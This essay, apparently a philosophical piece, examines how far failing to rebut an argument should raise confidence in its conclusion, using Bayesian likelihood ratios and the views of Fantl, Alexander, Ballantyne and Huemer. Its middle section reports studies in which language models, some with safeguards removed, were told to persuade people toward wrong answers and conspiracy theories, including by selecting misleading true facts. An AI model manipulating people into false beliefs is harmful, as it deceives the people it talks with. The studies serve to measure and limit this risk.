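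Few people can be that bad at judging arguments, but a milder version is probably common. Fantl points out that confirmation bias, the tendency to evaluate arguments in a way that protects existing beliefs, leads people to see flaws in sound arguments as well as unsound ones. An apparent flaw may then give them little reason to become more confident that the argument is misleading. The reader in the middle row of the table, who wrongly faults a tenth of good arguments, should lower a 10% probability to about 6% when he thinks he has found a flaw. If he wrongly faulted 40% of them, he should leave it at 10%.

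### The upper bound, and a shortcut

A true conclusion can have an unrebutted argument at most 100% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed one divided by the false-success rate. This limit holds whether or not the model's assumptions do, and a reader can calculate it without knowing s or a. If he thinks he would fail to rebut the arguments for a fifth of the false claims in some field, his maximum ratio is 5, and an unrebutted argument can raise his probability for a conclusion from 10% to at most 36%. To go from 10% to above 50%, he would need a false-success rate below one in nine.

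Using the bound as the answer overstates the odds by a factor of 1/P(E|H), because it assumes that a true claim is almost certain to have a persuasive argument and so treats P(E|H) as 1. For the three readers in the table, this shortcut gives 13%, 22% and 58%, while the full calculation gives 11%, 16% and 44%. The error grows with the reader's skill because a skilled reader also rejects many bad arguments for true claims.

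The shortcut overstates the evidence most when true claims seldom have good arguments. Suppose s is 0.1 and the reader catches nine-tenths of flaws, with a and c as before. Only about 16% of true claims would end up with an unrebutted argument. The ratio is then about 2, so a prior of 10% should rise to 18%, but the shortcut raises it to 58%. It also never gives a ratio below one. For the inexperienced reader, whose ratio is 0.84, it gives 1.05, making weak evidence against the claim look like weak evidence for it. The shortcut is fairly safe in a subject like school geometry, where true claims usually have a known proof and a reader who knows the subject will accept it.

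### Fantl's version

Fantl reaches similar conclusions by starting from the belief that an argument threatens. He writes M for "the argument is misleading" and AF for "the argument is apparently flawless", and uses Bayes' rule in this form:

P(M|AF) = P(AF|M)P(M) / P(AF)

He assumes that someone knows an argument's conclusion is false if and only if they know the argument is misleading, so M replaces ¬H. For the reader who catches half of all flaws, P(M) is 0.9 and P(AF|M) is 0.40, so P(AF) is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 0.43. The formula gives an 84% probability that the argument is misleading, which leaves 16% for H, as before.

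Fantl introduces the formula by comparing arguments with coins. One flip that comes up heads is unsurprising whether or not the coin is weighted, so it hardly confirms that the coin is weighted towards heads. A thousand heads in a row would be very surprising from an unweighted coin, so they would strongly confirm that the coin is weighted. Similarly, if a reader should expect an argument to look flawless even if it is misleading, its looking flawless is only weak evidence that it is not misleading.

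A fair coin is as unlikely to produce 1,000 heads as any other exact sequence of 1,000 tosses. The run of heads is evidence of weighting because a weighted coin would be much more likely to produce it. If the weighted coin lands heads three times in four, a single head has a ratio of 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, and ten in a row have a ratio of about 58. With arguments too, the strength of the evidence depends on how probable E is if H is true as well as if H is false. If confirmation bias makes the reader in the middle row of the table dismiss half the arguments, good and bad alike, that he would otherwise have let through, his false-success rate falls from 40% to 20%. An unrebutted argument for a false claim would then surprise him more, but P(E|H) also falls by half, so the ratio stays at 1.75. Fantl notes that a bias against both good and bad arguments need not make an apparently flawless one stronger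 evidence.

Fantl derives a principle from the formula that he calls the Inertness of Unsurprising Error. If it would be sufficiently unsurprising for a misleading counterargument to look flawless, a person's knowledge can survive finding it flawless. "Sufficiently" means that the fraction P(AF|M)/P(AF) is at least 1, or so little below 1 that the person's confidence remains high enough for knowledge. Fantl proves in a footnote that the fraction is exactly 1 when misleading and non-misleading arguments are equally likely to look flawless. P(AF) is an average of those two probabilities, so if they are equal, P(AF) equals both.

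Under the principle, how much contrary evidence a person can receive and still know depends heavily on the prior. Fantl does not set a figure for knowledge, but if it requires a probability of 95%, a person who is 96% sure that a conclusion is false can still know this after evidence with a likelihood ratio of up to about 1.26. The reader with a ratio of 1.15 would keep his knowledge, and the one with a ratio of 1.75 would lose it. For someone who begins at 99%, the limit is about 5.2. "Inert" is a little misleading as a name for this. At a ratio of 1.75, the person who was 99% sure may still know that the argument is misleading, but the probability that its conclusion is true has risen by almost three-quarters, from 1% to about 1.7%.

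Fantl thinks that the principle often protects amateurs. An argument that convinces many intelligent opponents is unlikely to contain obvious mistakes, and he thinks a novice is about as likely to fall for a clever misleading argument as to respond correctly to a good one. In the model, c is then close to 1 and the reader misses flaws about as often as he accepts good arguments. Those values give a ratio near one, but lack of expertise alone does not, as the X-ray case shows.

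It follows that an argument with no visible flaw should move an expert more than an amateur, and Nathan Ballantyne finds this suspicious. He suggests an amateur could reason that, since an expert who found the argument flawless would have to become less confident, the amateur should too. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, answers that the amateur may presume an expert would find the mistake. Learning that an expert had looked and found nothing would give the amateur additional evidence. The numbers support this reply. A reader who catches a tenth of flaws would miss the flaw in the arguments for 648 of the 900 false claims, while a reader who catches nine-tenths would miss it for only 72. An expert would therefore find the flaw in at least 576 of the 648 arguments that fool the amateur. But the amateur keeps his belief only because he has learned less from the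 argument than an expert would, and that doesn't help him if the belief is wrong.

### Testing Alexander's premise

Alexander's reason for keeping his prior, in the wording that Slate Star Codex reprints, was that a false argument "sounds just as convincing as a true argument". Taken literally, this compares flawed arguments with good ones. It says that the reader lets both through equally often, which in the model means that r equals a. The condition for a ratio of one is c(1 − r) = 1 − a, so his premise is enough only if c is 1. When r equals a, the reader's skill cancels out and the ratio becomes

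(1 − s) + s/c

The first reader in the table fits this description. He faults 10% of flawed arguments and 10% of good ones, so he cannot tell them apart, yet his ratio is still 1.15. If only 30% of false claims could have a compelling argument, his ratio would be 2.4, and an unrebutted argument should raise his confidence in the claim from 10% to 21%. dkl9 relies on this difference in how often true and false claims can have compelling arguments when saying that a clever arguer provides weak evidence rather than none.

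Alexander could correctly reply that the whole ratio of 1.15 comes from somebody having produced a compelling-looking argument. The chance of that is 92% if the claim is true (60% with a good argument and 32% with a flawed one) and 80% if it is false. Trying to find the flaw contributes a factor of exactly one, so it doesn't change the odds. If the reader already knew that such a book existed and allowed for it in his prior, he should ignore how convincing he finds it, as Alexander recommends.

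Alexander's changes of mind over Velikovsky are some evidence that his premise is true of him, because they suggest that he was accepting good and bad arguments alike. The rival theories that also seemed proven to him traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or tsunamis from a meteor strike. At least three of these four explanations must be wrong, so he certainly found some false theories convincing. But he would not have come across the false theories for which nobody could write a persuasive book, so the example cannot show that c is 1.

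The premise looks false as a claim about people in general. Hahn (2016) cites empirical research suggesting that better arguments tend to be more persuasive, but allows that weak arguments sometimes have more influence than they deserve. In the model, that means good arguments usually survive more often than flawed ones, so the ratio is usually above one. dkl9 says a person for whom others can easily write convincing arguments for falsehoods is "convinced by the wrong things", which makes a ratio near one sound like a fault to correct. Alexander treats it as a limitation that he would need thirty years of studying Near Eastern history to remove. An average across many subjects doesn't show that he is wrong about a field he knows little about, and ignoring a ratio slightly above one there may make almost no difference to his beliefs. If he gives a new chronology one chance in a thousand, a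 ratio of 1.15 raises it to about 1.15 chances in a thousand. Ignoring the ratio would cause a larger error in a field where he could catch nine-tenths of the flaws, because a ratio of 7.15 should move him from 10% to 44%.

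## Estimating how often false conclusions get compelling arguments

The false-success rate limits how strongly an unrebutted argument can support its conclusion, so even a rough estimate is useful. Published error rates do not measure it, but a reader can estimate it by counting the incompatible theories that have convinced him, by recording how his past verdicts on arguments turned out, or by using experiments in which the same persuader defends both true and false answers. All of these estimates are biased, though not always in the same direction.

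### Counting theories that cannot all be true

Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky's theory because he read rival historians whose theories could not all be true. He did not have to find a mistake in any of the books or know which theory, if any, was right. He reports much the same experience on Slate Star Codex with unorthodox medical theories that attribute everything to some obscure chemical in the body.

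A reader can use such an experience to estimate how often false conclusions get compelling arguments. Suppose he reads eight books that give mutually exclusive explanations of the flood legend, and can find no flaw in six of them (invented figures). At most one explanation is true. If it is among the six, he found no flaw in five of the seven false ones, or 71%. If it is one of the two he faulted, he found no flaw in six of the seven false ones, or 86%. If all eight are false, the figure is six of eight, or 75%. The rate is therefore at least 71%, and the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.71, or 1.4. Another book of this kind that he could not rebut would raise the probability of its explanation from 10% to at most 13%.

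A reader who finds k out of n mutually exclusive theories compelling has a false-success rate of at least (k − 1)/(n − 1) among them. This estimate can be badly off when n is small. Someone who has read two incompatible books and believed both gets a rate of 100%, based on a single false theory. Even with eight books, a reader whose long-run rate was only 50% would find at least five of seven false theories compelling about 23% of the time.

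The theories must also exclude one another. A legend might combine memories of two disasters, and two authors who each describe one of them could then both be partly right. It is safer to compare what each book says about the main cause. The reader must also have looked for flaws in every book, not just skimmed it.

Fantl points out that controversial questions often have apparently flawless arguments on both sides. At most one side can be right, so he infers that a very high proportion of apparently flawless arguments have false conclusions. For a yes-or-no question with equally many such arguments on each side, the proportion is only half. It is also a proportion of compelling arguments, whereas the false-success rate is a proportion of false conclusions. But a reader can get the false-success rate from the same observation, because one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question is false.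 If he has studied the best case for each side of 20 such questions and could fault neither side on 12 of them, then he could not fault the case for the false answer on at least 12 of the 20, so the rate is at least 60% and the ratio is at most 1.7.

Selection biases both counts, because false theories without a persuasive advocate seldom reach a reader. Questions also tend to stay controversial when both sides have able advocates. For example, of 100 false theories about the ancient world, 20 might find a publisher. If a reader can find no flaw in 15 of those 20, he measures a rate of 75%. If he had also read the other 80 as manuscripts and found no flaw in 8 of them, his rate across all 100 would have been 23%.

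The 75% is still the right figure for the next published book, provided that the reader's prior already allows for the theory having found a publisher. The ratio for his failure to find a flaw is then at most 1.3. The ratio for everything that happened, including the book's publication, could be as high as 6.7, because only 15 of the 100 false theories were both published and convincing. It may be well above 1.3 if true theories find publishers more easily than false ones. The 75% would be the wrong figure for theories he hears from acquaintances, since no publisher has weeded out the weak ones.

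### Following up old arguments

Counting rival theories gives only an upper limit on the ratio, but a record of past judgements can give the ratio itself, because the record covers both true and false conclusions.

After examining an argument, the reader records its conclusion in a form that a later test could settle, along with the kind of argument, how long he spent on it and whether he found a flaw. He needs to include the arguments in which he did find one. He also records what result would settle the question, so that he can't later choose a test that favors his view. Then he waits for the results. A change of mind doesn't count as a result, as Alexander's reversals over Velikovsky show.

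Suppose that after some years the reader knows the truth about 50 of the claims, and that 20 were true and 30 false (these figures and the others in this part are invented). He had found no flaw in the arguments for 14 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones. His false-success rate is 9/30, or 30%. The rate for true claims is 14/20, or 70%, so the likelihood ratio is 2.3.

If he had recorded only the arguments that convinced him, he would have 23 entries, of which 9 (39%) had false conclusions. That percentage depends on how many false claims he happened to read about, so it can't be used as the false-success rate. If he had read arguments for 10 true claims and 90 false ones, and judged them equally well, he would have believed 7 of the true claims and 27 of the false ones. Then 79% of the arguments that convinced him would have had false conclusions, although his false-success rate would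 still be 30%.

Philosophers of science argue about a similar mistake, the base-rate fallacy. One well-known argument against trusting current scientific theories is that many successful past theories turned out to be false. The main argument on the other side is that we can infer a theory's truth from its success. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender consider the charge that both arguments commit the fallacy, and use it to explain why the dispute seems impossible to resolve. We can't learn how often false theories succeed from a list of successful but false theories, however long, without also counting the false theories that failed.

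Unsettled cases differ from settled ones, so leaving them out distorts the record. A forecast of next year's inflation can be checked within two years, while a claim about why a Bronze Age city fell may never be settled. Within a subject, people usually discover crude mistakes before subtle ones. Readers who leave out the unsettled cases will therefore tend to underestimate how easily they are fooled.

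He can work out the extremes to see how much this matters. Suppose 20 more claims in his record are still open, and he found no flaw in the arguments for 16 of them. If those 16 are false and the other 4 are true, he was fooled by 25 of 46 false claims, or 54%. If those 16 are true and the other 4 are false, he was fooled by 9 of 34, or 26%. The likelihood ratio could be anywhere between about 1.1 and 3.1.

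Such a record takes years to build. Reconstructing one from memory is quicker but unreliable, because people remember their dramatic reversals and, once they know an answer, easily believe they had doubts all along. It may be better to read both sides of disputes that ended long ago. A law student who commented on the Slate Star Codex version of Alexander's essay had been researching the history of eugenics, and said that virtually everyone involved, including US Supreme Court judges, had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. He already knew what later generations thought of the policy, which may have affected how he read the arguments. Readers could reduce this problem by asking a friend to choose disputes they have never heard of and remove the names and dates.

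### Experiments with true and false answers

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer in advance and can choose at random whether the persuader must defend it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, did this with factual claims about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and kept 68, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. They selected 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles, looking for claims whose false versions were plausible and whose wording did not give the answer away.

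Each participant first judged a claim true or false. Then GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, argued for an answer the researchers had picked at random. The conversation had three rounds, and the participant could ask questions before judging the claim again. The model had sources to cite for either answer. The study produced 448 usable sessions. The counts in the last column below follow from the percentages Rahman and colleagues report.

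| Participant's first answer | Model defended | Sessions | Participant agreed with the model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | the right answer | 135 | 121 |
| Same as the model's | the wrong answer | 90 | 73 |
| Different | the right answer | 83 | 62 |
| Different | the wrong answer | 140 | 71 |

The simplest way to calculate a likelihood ratio is to ignore the first answers. Participants ended up agreeing with the model in 183 of the 218 sessions (135 + 83) where it defended the right answer, or 84%, and in 144 of the 230 sessions where it defended the wrong answer, or 63%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 1.34.

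But participants knew something about COVID-19 before the conversation. Their first answers matched the model's in 62% of the sessions in which it was right and 39% of those in which it was wrong, a ratio of 1.58. So agreement with the model was a better sign of truth before the conversation than after it.

Participants who began by disagreeing with the model give a better measure of what its arguments contributed, because their first opinion is held fixed. They switched to the model's answer in 62 of 83 sessions when it was right (75%) and in 71 of 140 when it was wrong (51%), so a switch was 1.47 times as likely when the model was right. By that ratio, a person who gave the model's answer a 10% probability and was then won over should raise that probability to 14%. Of the 133 changes of mind, 71 were from a right answer to a wrong one.

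If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval for this ratio would be about 1.2 to 1.8. The true uncertainty is larger because each participant took part in several sessions. The ratio was 1.28 for participants with mainstream views and 1.84 for the sceptics, but each percentage is based on between 40 and 76 sessions, so the difference may be due to chance.

The ratio was even closer to one with a newer model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They had about half the participants begin with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, questioned Claude Opus 4.5, which had instructions to defend one of the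 two, and then chose again. Their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which could easily be chance.

If the model defended each side equally often, that figure determines the gap between the two success rates, though not the rates themselves. Accuracy is then the average of how often people agree with the model when it is right and how often they disagree when it is wrong. An accuracy of 48.75% therefore means that they agreed with wrong answers 2.5 percentage points more often than with right ones. For example, they might have agreed with 70% of right answers and 72.5% of wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 0.97.

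Participants did better when they heard both sides. When two copies of the model defended opposite statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Rahman and colleagues also tested debates, and found that accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single persuader. The single-persuader figures are the relevant ones for a reader who has heard only one side.

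In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a wider gap between persuasion toward right answers and persuasion toward wrong ones. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader who was randomly assigned on each question to steer them to the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, got people to choose the right answer 85.1% of the time and the wrong one 35.4% of the time, a ratio of 2.4. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 88.6% and 45.7%, a ratio of 1.9.

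However, people who worked alone chose the right option 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8% of the time, a ratio of 2.4 without any persuasion. Much of the gap therefore reflects what the quiz takers already knew.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how strongly people believed a claim instead of which of two answers they chose. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model that argued against one was nearly always right. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and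 fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the sizes of these changes were not significantly different.

Very large changes of mind were a better guide. In the same experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points towards the model's position when it was debunking their theory, but only 7% did when it was promoting the theory, a ratio of 2.3. Costello and colleagues noticed this only after examining the data, though they found the same pattern in their fourth experiment. The scale may explain part of the difference. Participants began at 55 on average, so a 40-point rise would take a typical person to 95, close to the maximum, while a 40-point fall would leave them at 15.

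In three of these experiments, the choice of claims made people easier to mislead than they would usually be. Rahman and colleagues looked for plausible falsehoods, Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, and Costello and colleagues asked people for theories they were undecided about. The results are a reasonable guide for people reading outside their field, but they probably overstate how often false claims fool readers in subjects they know.

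### Changing one's mind and failing to rebut

The experiments counted how often people changed an answer or belief, not how often they failed to find a flaw in the argument. Someone who followed Alexander's policy would count as unpersuaded even if he had no rebuttal. Others change their answer without looking for a flaw, because the speaker sounds expert or because they want the conversation to end. GPT-4o persuaded 51% of participants to accept a wrong answer, but their false-success rate could be higher or lower than that.

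This problem might not change the ratio. Suppose only people who could find no flaw changed their minds, and 80% of them did so whether the model was right or wrong. Dividing both success rates by 0.8 gives 93% and 63%, and the ratio is still 1.47. But people may well resist a false answer because it conflicts with other things they know, even when they cannot say what is wrong with the argument. If 80% of those who found no flaw accepted right answers and only 60% accepted wrong ones, the rates for E would be 93% and 85%, and the ratio would be 1.1. In that case, a ratio based on changes of mind overstates how strong the evidence from an unrebutted argument is.

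Ratings of argument quality are closer to what E describes, but the results are mixed. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger on average (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84). Across all four experiments, in the conversations where the model followed its instructions, the arguments against scored higher on a combined rating of strength, informativeness, tone and impartiality.

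The same researchers had the model correct its false claims in a second conversation with participants, after it had promoted a theory to them. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. An experiment that measured E directly would ask participants to state the flaw in the argument before anyone corrected them, and experts would judge whether the flaw was real.

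### Arguments written by AI

Language models can now out-argue very skilled people, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched several models against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time, but the models still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. Debaters who returned after coaching that included practice against the AI were still 4.1 points behind. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed. The issues were British policy proposals, and the researchers could not mark any answer as true, so the results show persuasive power but can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

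Under the model from the previous section, this power should help false claims more than true ones. A true claim may already have a good argument, but a false claim without one succeeds only if somebody produces a convincing flawed argument. For the reader who catches half of all flaws, suppose AI raises c, the chance that an arguer without a good argument can produce a compelling one, from 0.8 to 1. The success rate then rises from 40% to 50% for false claims and from 70% to 74% for true claims, so the ratio of the true-claim rate to the false-claim rate falls from 1.75 to 1.48.

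AI may also make flaws harder to find. In the first of the debating experiments, the models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54, so the other person had far more to check. If the reader's chance of catching a flaw dropped from 50% to 30% as well, the ratio would be 1.17. But AI might also help people find good arguments for true claims that now lack them. If s went from 0.6 to 0.8, the ratio would rise to 1.23.

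Liu and colleagues tested AI and human persuaders on both right and wrong answers, and their results fit this prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the paid humans by 3.5 percentage points when defending right answers and by 10.3 when defending wrong ones. Part of the difference could be a ceiling effect, since the humans already succeeded with 85% of right answers. Even so, the ratio of success with right answers to success with wrong ones fell from 2.4 for the humans to 1.9 for Claude. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the advantage over humans was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but that comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

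The advantage also shrank with experience. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while the human persuaders showed no such decline. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. A misleading model may therefore fool a reader less often after the first few encounters.

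How much AI increases belief in false claims also depends on the model and its instructions. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than 20 points when told to promote them. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its average effect when promoting a theory was 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction. Its effect when arguing against a theory hardly changed.

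In all three of the GPT-4o experiments, most of what the model said in favour of conspiracy theories was true, and even the most accurate quarter of those conversations increased belief, by between 5 and 12 points on average. The model could mislead with true statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A reader who checked every statement might therefore find nothing false, and would also need to look for what had been left out.

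## Adjusting for the skill of the reader and of other critics

Failing to find a flaw is informative only for someone who would probably have found it if it existed. A person who checks a long proof only for spelling mistakes will notice no logical error, whether or not the proof contains one. Most readers of difficult arguments do better, by an amount that depends on r, their chance of finding a real flaw, and a, their chance of imagining one.

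### What the reader's own check adds

In the base example, the reader with r = a = 0.1 has a likelihood ratio of 1.15 when he finds no flaw. This ratio comes entirely from the fact that somebody has produced a compelling argument, which happens for 92% of true claims and 80% of false ones. His own check adds nothing, because the ratio is also 1.15 when he thinks he has found a flaw, which happens with 9.2% of true claims and 8% of false ones. In either case, he should raise a 10% probability to 11%.

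With a kept at 0.1, a more skilled reader gets different answers in the two cases:

| r | Ratio if he finds no flaw | Probability of H | Ratio if he thinks he has found one | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 11% | 1.15 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 16% | 0.55 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 7.15 | 44% | 0.48 | 5% |

Each ratio in the second column is 1.15 multiplied by whatever the check adds. For deductive arguments that factor is

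1 + w(r − a)/(1 − r)

where w is the share of good arguments among the compelling arguments for true claims, here 60 out of 92. The factor is above 1 only if r is greater than a, so a reader's failure to find a flaw supports the conclusion only if he faults flawed arguments more often than good ones. The same rule holds for inductive arguments, provided that good arguments are more common among those for true claims than among those for false ones. A large r is not enough. A hostile reader who objects to nine-tenths of everything he reads has an r of 0.9, but his a is also 0.9 and his check adds nothing.

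A reader's skill affects the value of finding no flaw much more than the value of finding one. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 quadruples the ratio for finding no flaw and barely changes the ratio for finding one. Even for a perfect reader, who caught every flaw and never imagined one, a refutation would have a ratio of 0.4 and would lower the probability of the claim only from 10% to about 4%. In this model an author with a good argument uses it, so a successful refutation shows that the author had none. An author never has a good argument for a false claim, but also lacks one for 40% of true claims.

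### Amateurs and sophisticated arguments

Fantl concludes from his views on expertise and unsurprising error that someone who knows a thing can often still know it after failing to answer an argument that relies on evidence or methods they aren't equipped to judge. He calls this the Novice Knowledge Principle and applies it to himself. Because he has little training in statistics, he describes himself as "the perfect dupe" for meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies) that purport to show that psychic phenomena exist.

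The principle also explains some warning signs. The historian Daniel Pipes listed obscure evidence and an excess of learned detail among the marks of an untrustworthy conspiracy theory. Neither makes a theory false, but Fantl points out that both make a reader less likely to be able to judge the evidence, which lowers r in the model.

An amateur gets this protection only if his belief rests on something he can judge. For example, he may be unable to assess temperature records but able to recognise that climate scientists agree about global warming. A dissenter's technical paper then gives him little reason to change his mind. Fantl admits that not everyone can judge sources reliably, and cites a 2016 report from the Stanford History Education Group that found students from middle school to college badly prepared to do so. The principle also doesn't help if the belief and the counterargument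 depend on the same ability. People are confident that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has seen one, so someone who seems to see one can't dismiss the sight by claiming to be unskilled at seeing, since his original belief also depends on sight.

Ballantyne agrees that amateurs may reject an article in which industry-funded scientists deny that smoking causes cancer, even if they can't find the mistake. He thinks they may do so because they know that experts agree and that the scientists have a motive to mislead, but he doubts that their ignorance of the methods gives them a further reason. Fantl also allows that people can know some things simply because they feel obvious. Ballantyne objects that an amateur's sense of what is obvious was never trained on a representative sample of the evidence. He also argues that if an expert who found no flaw in an argument would have to change their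 view, an amateur who found none should too, because he sees no reason why knowing only a little about a subject should protect a confident view.

Fantl replied that some things are so obvious that people can know them without expertise. Nobody has to be a moral philosopher to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. Amateurs also have other kinds of strong support for many beliefs, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun, and he sees no reason why an argument they cannot evaluate must always defeat that support.

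We can answer the worry about dabbling more exactly with the base example. Suppose the reader with r = a = 0.1, who is at 11% after finding no flaw, considers studying until his r is 0.9. He should expect about a 16% chance of still finding no flaw, which would raise him to 44%, and an 84% chance of thinking he had found one, which would lower him to 5%. The weighted average of these outcomes is 11%, where he already is. Ballantyne's amateur considers only the case in which the expert finds nothing. But Ballantyne is right that the amateur deserves no credit for his position. Studying would probably bring him closer to the truth, although he can't say in advance which way it would move him.

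Ballantyne also worries that people will apply Fantl's principles when they only think they know something. Fantl accepts that they can, and compares the principles to the rule that an empty gun is safe to fire, which is true but dangerous to someone who wrongly believes the gun is empty. A reader who uses a prior and a likelihood ratio avoids part of this problem because he doesn't have to decide first whether his belief is knowledge, but his prior may still be badly wrong.

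Fantl makes a less convincing claim about experts. He holds that an expert who reads an argument and finds no flaw may lose her knowledge that it is misleading, but that she need not be willing, before reading it, to lower her confidence in that case. On a Bayesian view, if finding no flaw should lower her confidence, she should be willing beforehand to lower it. If she is 99% sure that the conclusion is false and has an r of 0.9, she can calculate before reading that finding no flaw should lower her confidence to about 93%.

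### Whether to rely on lay judgement at all

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005), Michael Huemer argues that ordinary people should usually not evaluate the arguments on controversial public questions for themselves. He compares three strategies for someone who wants to gain true beliefs and avoid false ones. Credulity means finding out what most experts think and believing it. Skepticism means suspending judgement at once. Critical Thinking, as he defines it, means assessing the evidence and arguments on their merits and giving no weight to the fact that an expert holds a view.

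When the experts agree, as they do about evolution, a critical thinker who ends up agreeing with them has gained nothing over Credulity. If he disagrees, the mistake is more likely to be his, since they are intelligent and well informed and have spent much longer on the subject. If he ends up undecided, he has probably missed a true belief. Credulity is therefore better in these cases. When the experts are divided, as they are about gun control, even people with their advantages do not seem reliable on the question. A lay reader who forms a firm opinion then has little reason to trust it, so Skepticism is better. Huemer compares thinking for oneself about such questions to diagnosing one's own abdominal pains.

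Huemer also imagines a sincere student who has passed a critical thinking course, studies the foundations of ethics, and reports that the correct view is non-cognitivism (roughly, the view that moral statements do not express beliefs that can be true or false). Few professors would adopt non-cognitivism because of that report. Huemer asks why the student should trust the result if the student's methods are too unreliable for the professor to trust it.

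This point seems right, and it applies to r and a. A reader should give his own failure to find a flaw no more weight than he would give the same failure by a stranger with the same record. If he would give little weight to an average reader's failure to find a mistake in a book on Bronze Age chronology, he should give little weight to his own, unless he has evidence that he is better than average at judging such books.

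One natural response is to combine the experts' opinions with one's own assessment. One can test this with Huemer's own analogy. He imagines two instruments that detect some property, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 60%, and says that a person who can use only one should use the better one. Suppose the person can use both, starts at even odds, and the instruments make their errors independently. If the instruments agree, their answer has a probability of 86%. If they disagree, the better instrument's answer has a probability of 73%. The weaker instrument therefore affects how confident the person should be, though never which answer is more probable.

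Huemer accepts that extra information should, on average, help an ideal reasoner. But he thinks it is dangerous for real people, who tend to give their own impressions too much weight, and he thinks the benefit is too small to justify the risk. Measured values of r and a would reduce this danger by limiting how far a reader may change his view. Also, if a lay reader learned the subject from the experts' books, his errors are unlikely to be independent of theirs.

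Huemer's critics mostly attack his description of critical thinking. Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, argues that Huemer never specifies which skills the thinker has, such as recognising fallacies, checking validity or detecting bias, and that without knowing them nobody can compare the thinker's reliability with the experts'. Vaidya also objects that Credulity already requires critical thinking, because a person must work out who the experts are and what most of them believe. Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, makes a similar case by defending a "reasonable" form of credulity. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) objects that real critical thinkers do not reject all intellectual authority and that Huemer's notion of responsibility is too individualistic.

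Vaidya also argues that critical thinking has value beyond reliability. On his view, public debate in a democracy aims at agreement that people reach through their own reasoning, which citizens cannot give if they only defer. *Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson 2022) accepts that someone else is better placed to answer nearly any question you might investigate, but argues that working through a question yourself can be valuable even when the attempt fails. These may be good reasons to read the book on the pharaohs, but they do not make an amateur's failure to find a flaw stronger evidence about the dates.

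The objection about choosing experts is harder to set aside. A reader who can't judge archaeological arguments may still be good at checking credentials or noticing that reviewers have declared a financial interest. These are separate skills with their own error rates, and Huemer's advice depends on them. He accepts that people have to think for themselves about private decisions on which no expert has written. He also accepts that they may do better than the experts if bias has kept many experts from applying the methods of critical thinking, but they need evidence that the experts are worse in this respect than ordinary people.

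Huemer considers the objection that most experts on reasoning recommend Critical Thinking, so a lay reader who followed Credulity would reject his paper. He answers that he wrote the paper for philosophers, who cannot defer to expert opinion on his thesis until enough of them have assessed it. If they accept the thesis, they can pass it on to lay people.

### How to measure r and a

A reader can measure r and a by judging a mix of sound and flawed arguments when someone else knows which are which. A friend who knows the subject could take 40 sound arguments from reliable textbooks and introduce a subtle flaw into half of them, for example by removing a control group or using one word in two senses. Some of the changes should be omissions, because an argument can mislead by leaving something out. The reader then decides whether each argument is flawed and writes down any flaw he finds.

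Suppose the reader identifies the real flaw in 9 of the 20 flawed arguments and objects to 4 of the 20 good ones (all the scores here are invented). Then his r is 0.45 and his a is 0.2, and with the base example's other numbers, finding no flaw gives a ratio of about 1.5. If he objects to the wrong step of a flawed argument, the friend should not count that towards r but should record it separately, because the reader would not have called that argument unrebutted.

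Forty arguments give only rough estimates. The 95% interval would be about 26% to 66% for r and about 8% to 42% for a, so the reader could not be sure that r was greater than a. With 100 arguments of each kind and the same percentages, the intervals would be about 36% to 55% and 13% to 29%, which do not overlap.

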